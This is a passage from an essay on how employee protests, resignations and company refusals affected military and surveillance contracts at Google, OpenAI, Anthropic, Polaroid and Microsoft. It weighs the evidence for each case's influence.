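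The later growth was much faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced the Gemini platform with the words "The future of American warfare is here" (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees*, 2025). The platform had 1.5 million daily users within six months, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026).

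### The Pentagon's doubts in 2026

The 2018 protests also affected how the Pentagon saw Google. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven. Their concern grew after Google and OpenAI employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) puts the number of signers at more than 30. A former official told the Times that some people in the Trump administration feared Google would agree to a broad contract and then back out again.

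Turner takes some credit for this. He had told Dean and nearly half of the other Google signatories about the brief, and he believes it made the Pentagon more hesitant. The report supports him on how some officials felt, but its sources were anonymous, and it doesn't show that anyone in the Pentagon delayed or changed a decision as a result.

Other officials seem to have been less worried. On 10 March, about a day after the brief became public, Emil Michael told Bloomberg that the Pentagon was giving its staff Google's AI agents and was already discussing their use on classified networks (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). The next day, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) described Google as quietly expanding its Pentagon business while its two rivals quarrelled in public.

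Google signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That was seven weeks after the brief and the same day organisers sent Pichai the letter from more than 600 employees. The letter therefore came too late to have much influence. The brief might have delayed the agreement by a few weeks, but negotiations over classified work could easily take that long anyway.

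The officials' doubts may even have worked against the protesters, because a supplier that has withdrawn once may have to accept worse terms to regain a customer's trust. Axios reported that Google's terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, but no published account shows that Google gave up its limits to regain the officials' trust.

### Refusal by a whole company

In Anthropic's case, a whole company declined the Pentagon's terms. Its Claude models were the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and they powered the language features of Palantir's Maven platform. Michael admitted that he couldn't simply turn on other models, because integrating them into classified systems takes a lot of work. According to CSIS, he also promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model.

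*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. So replacing even a supplier it depended on took about seven months. The next company to refuse will probably cause less disruption, because the Pentagon now has agreements with several others.

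There was never much sign that Google's withdrawal from Maven had made the rest of the industry reluctant to take military work. In 2020, Poulson found that, among the best-known technology companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be avoiding major military and police contracts. Andrew Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. He concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer and that its contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Despite those rules, such firms may be willing to take over a contract when a competitor leaves.

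Protest seems to have had more effect on the terms of OpenAI's deal. After the company signed with the Pentagon in February, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. A lawyer quoted in the article thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic mass surveillance.

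OpenAI had to worry about its customers as well as its staff, so we can't tell which group persuaded Altman. Google's deal got much less attention. The anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan suspected the company was hoping people had moved on.

### The drone swarm contest

Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest in February 2026, after an ethics review, is better evidence that objections inside a company can stop a project. Google had already passed the first round. The review probably mattered, but the internal records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) don't prove that it decided the outcome. A spokesperson later said Google wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective.

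Protesters can't claim much direct credit for Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. It came two weeks before Turner's petition to Dean, and few of Google's staff may have known that the company had entered. According to a fuller version of the report, UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed by the withdrawal. An engineer who refuses such work therefore can't assume that all her colleagues privately agree with her.

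The contest continued with OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the competitors. Its later stages were to include sharing information about targets and "launch to termination". Anthropic had also applied, after concluding that its proposal didn't cross its own red lines, but the Pentagon didn't select it. Google's decision therefore kept its staff out of the project, but the Pentagon still had willing suppliers.

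### A few stars or a hundred engineers

Turner argued that a few stars drive the important teams in AI, so he had placed his hopes in Dean rather than in a hundred ordinary engineers. Losing Dean could have damaged the product the Pentagon wanted to buy.

Some evidence supports this. Jäger and colleagues found that German firms had more trouble replacing workers with scarce skills, and few people have Dean's skills. The New York Times report mentioned that several top researchers had signed the brief, which suggests that officials noticed who had signed as well as how many. The nine engineers who refused to build the air gap were also influential, and they got their way without a mass campaign.

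In the Maven protest, however, Google gave in to thousands of signatures and about a dozen resignations by people who weren't famous. Liguori was a research engineer with no special power over Gemini. About two weeks after she resigned, Google gave way on its lifetime ban on criticism, and Breese credits her with helping to bring this about. But Google gave up very little by making this promise, and its military contracts continued.

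Mayrhofer was more senior. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that he told colleagues his departure had become "unavoidable". Google kept the agreement. But he worked on Android security and resigned after Google had signed, so his case is a poor test of what someone essential to Gemini could have achieved before the signing. Dean's departure in August doesn't test this either, because he didn't make leaving conditional on the contract.

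Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. This inference assumes that such a threat would have worked, so it can't also be evidence that it would have. Dean may have threatened to leave, and Pichai may have signed anyway.

Google also had more to lose by giving in than in 2018. Maven was a small contract, and the company could drop it without much fear of punishment. By April 2026, Google had watched the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Pichai might not have risked the same treatment even for Dean.

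### Who is left afterwards

Resignations can weaken the next protest. If the people most troubled by military work leave, those who remain will on average object to it less, and the company may fill the empty posts with people who know about the contracts when they join. This would be the same kind of sorting Schneider and colleagues found in their experiment on immoral work.

Far too few people have resigned over Google's contracts to change the average opinion of its workforce. Losing a few organisers could matter more. When Turner left, DeepMind lost someone who was willing to spend his holidays drafting contract terms.

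By May 2026, around 1,000 people had signed the open letter against military uses of Google's AI, compared with nearly 4,000 in 2018, even though the company has more than doubled its staff since then. Objectors may have left, but the drop could have other causes. Google dismissed dozens of protesters in 2024, and the reporter Nolan reports that some staff hadn't heard of the letter. Laura Nolan, a former employee with the same surname who resigned over Maven, said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Nearly all the DeepMind union members who voted in 2026 backed recognition, so the laboratory still had plenty of organised dissent.

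People who resign can also be useful outside the company. Poulson's resignation didn't stop Dragonfly by itself, but he later uncovered the subcontracts that other companies had won after Google left Maven. He could hardly have published that research while working for one of their competitors.

Automation may reduce the influence of those who stay. Laura Nolan thought that technology companies were cutting staff to spend more on AI, partly because they believed it might replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that smaller workforces had made protest harder. Both were relying on personal observation, but the reasoning is plausible. According to CSIS, many technology companies say that AI agents now do most of their software development under human supervision. If a manager can give a departing engineer's tasks to those agents, the company loses less when she leaves, so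 threatening to leave gives her less influence.

The people who decide what the agents should build may become harder to replace, which would make Turner's argument stronger than it was in 2018. Most employees would then also depend on a few highly paid colleagues to object for them.

### Polaroid in South Africa

A much older campaign, at Polaroid, continued after the company's first concession. In October 1970, Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid in Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in identity documents. The apartheid government made black South Africans carry passbooks that controlled where they could live and work. Hunter and Williams formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers' Movement and called for a boycott until the company left South Africa.

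Polaroid banned sales to the South African government and sent a group of employees to investigate. In January 1971, it announced that it would stay in the country for a trial period while its local distributor improved the pay of black workers. Williams resigned, and Polaroid dismissed Hunter.

In November 1977, the Boston Globe reported that the distributor had been secretly selling to the government despite the ban. Polaroid then ended the arrangement and left South Africa. The workers got what they had asked for, but seven years late and only after someone leaked proof of the sales to the press. That proof was much more damaging because it showed a broken promise, and Polaroid might never have promised to stop selling to the government without the workers' campaign.

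The South African government kept the pass laws until 1986, so losing Polaroid didn't stop it from running the system. The campaign had a larger effect on other companies. It was one of the first in the United States to press a business to leave South Africa over apartheid, and activists used similar methods against many others over the next fifteen years. No one at Polaroid in 1970 could have predicted that, which shows how hard it is to calculate in advance what a single refusal will achieve.

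### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft acted much faster. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been campaigning against the company's work for Israel since the previous year. Later in August, some of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed several protesters. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

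Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, and the order of events supports him. In May, after months of protest, Microsoft said an earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. By September, the protesters' demands were much the same, but the company had far more specific evidence. The journalists had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so employees may have had more influence by providing information than by occupying an office, although the protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to ignore what the journalists found.

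The effect on the customer was small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

Microsoft could cut off these services because its standard terms forbid customers to use them for mass surveillance of civilians. Google's staff could not get the same result as easily, because the company signed away that kind of control in both the Nimbus contract and the Pentagon agreement. If journalists revealed that either customer was doing something similar with Google's technology, executives who wanted to stop it might have to break a contract. Employees' demands are therefore much easier to grant if they object before the company signs.
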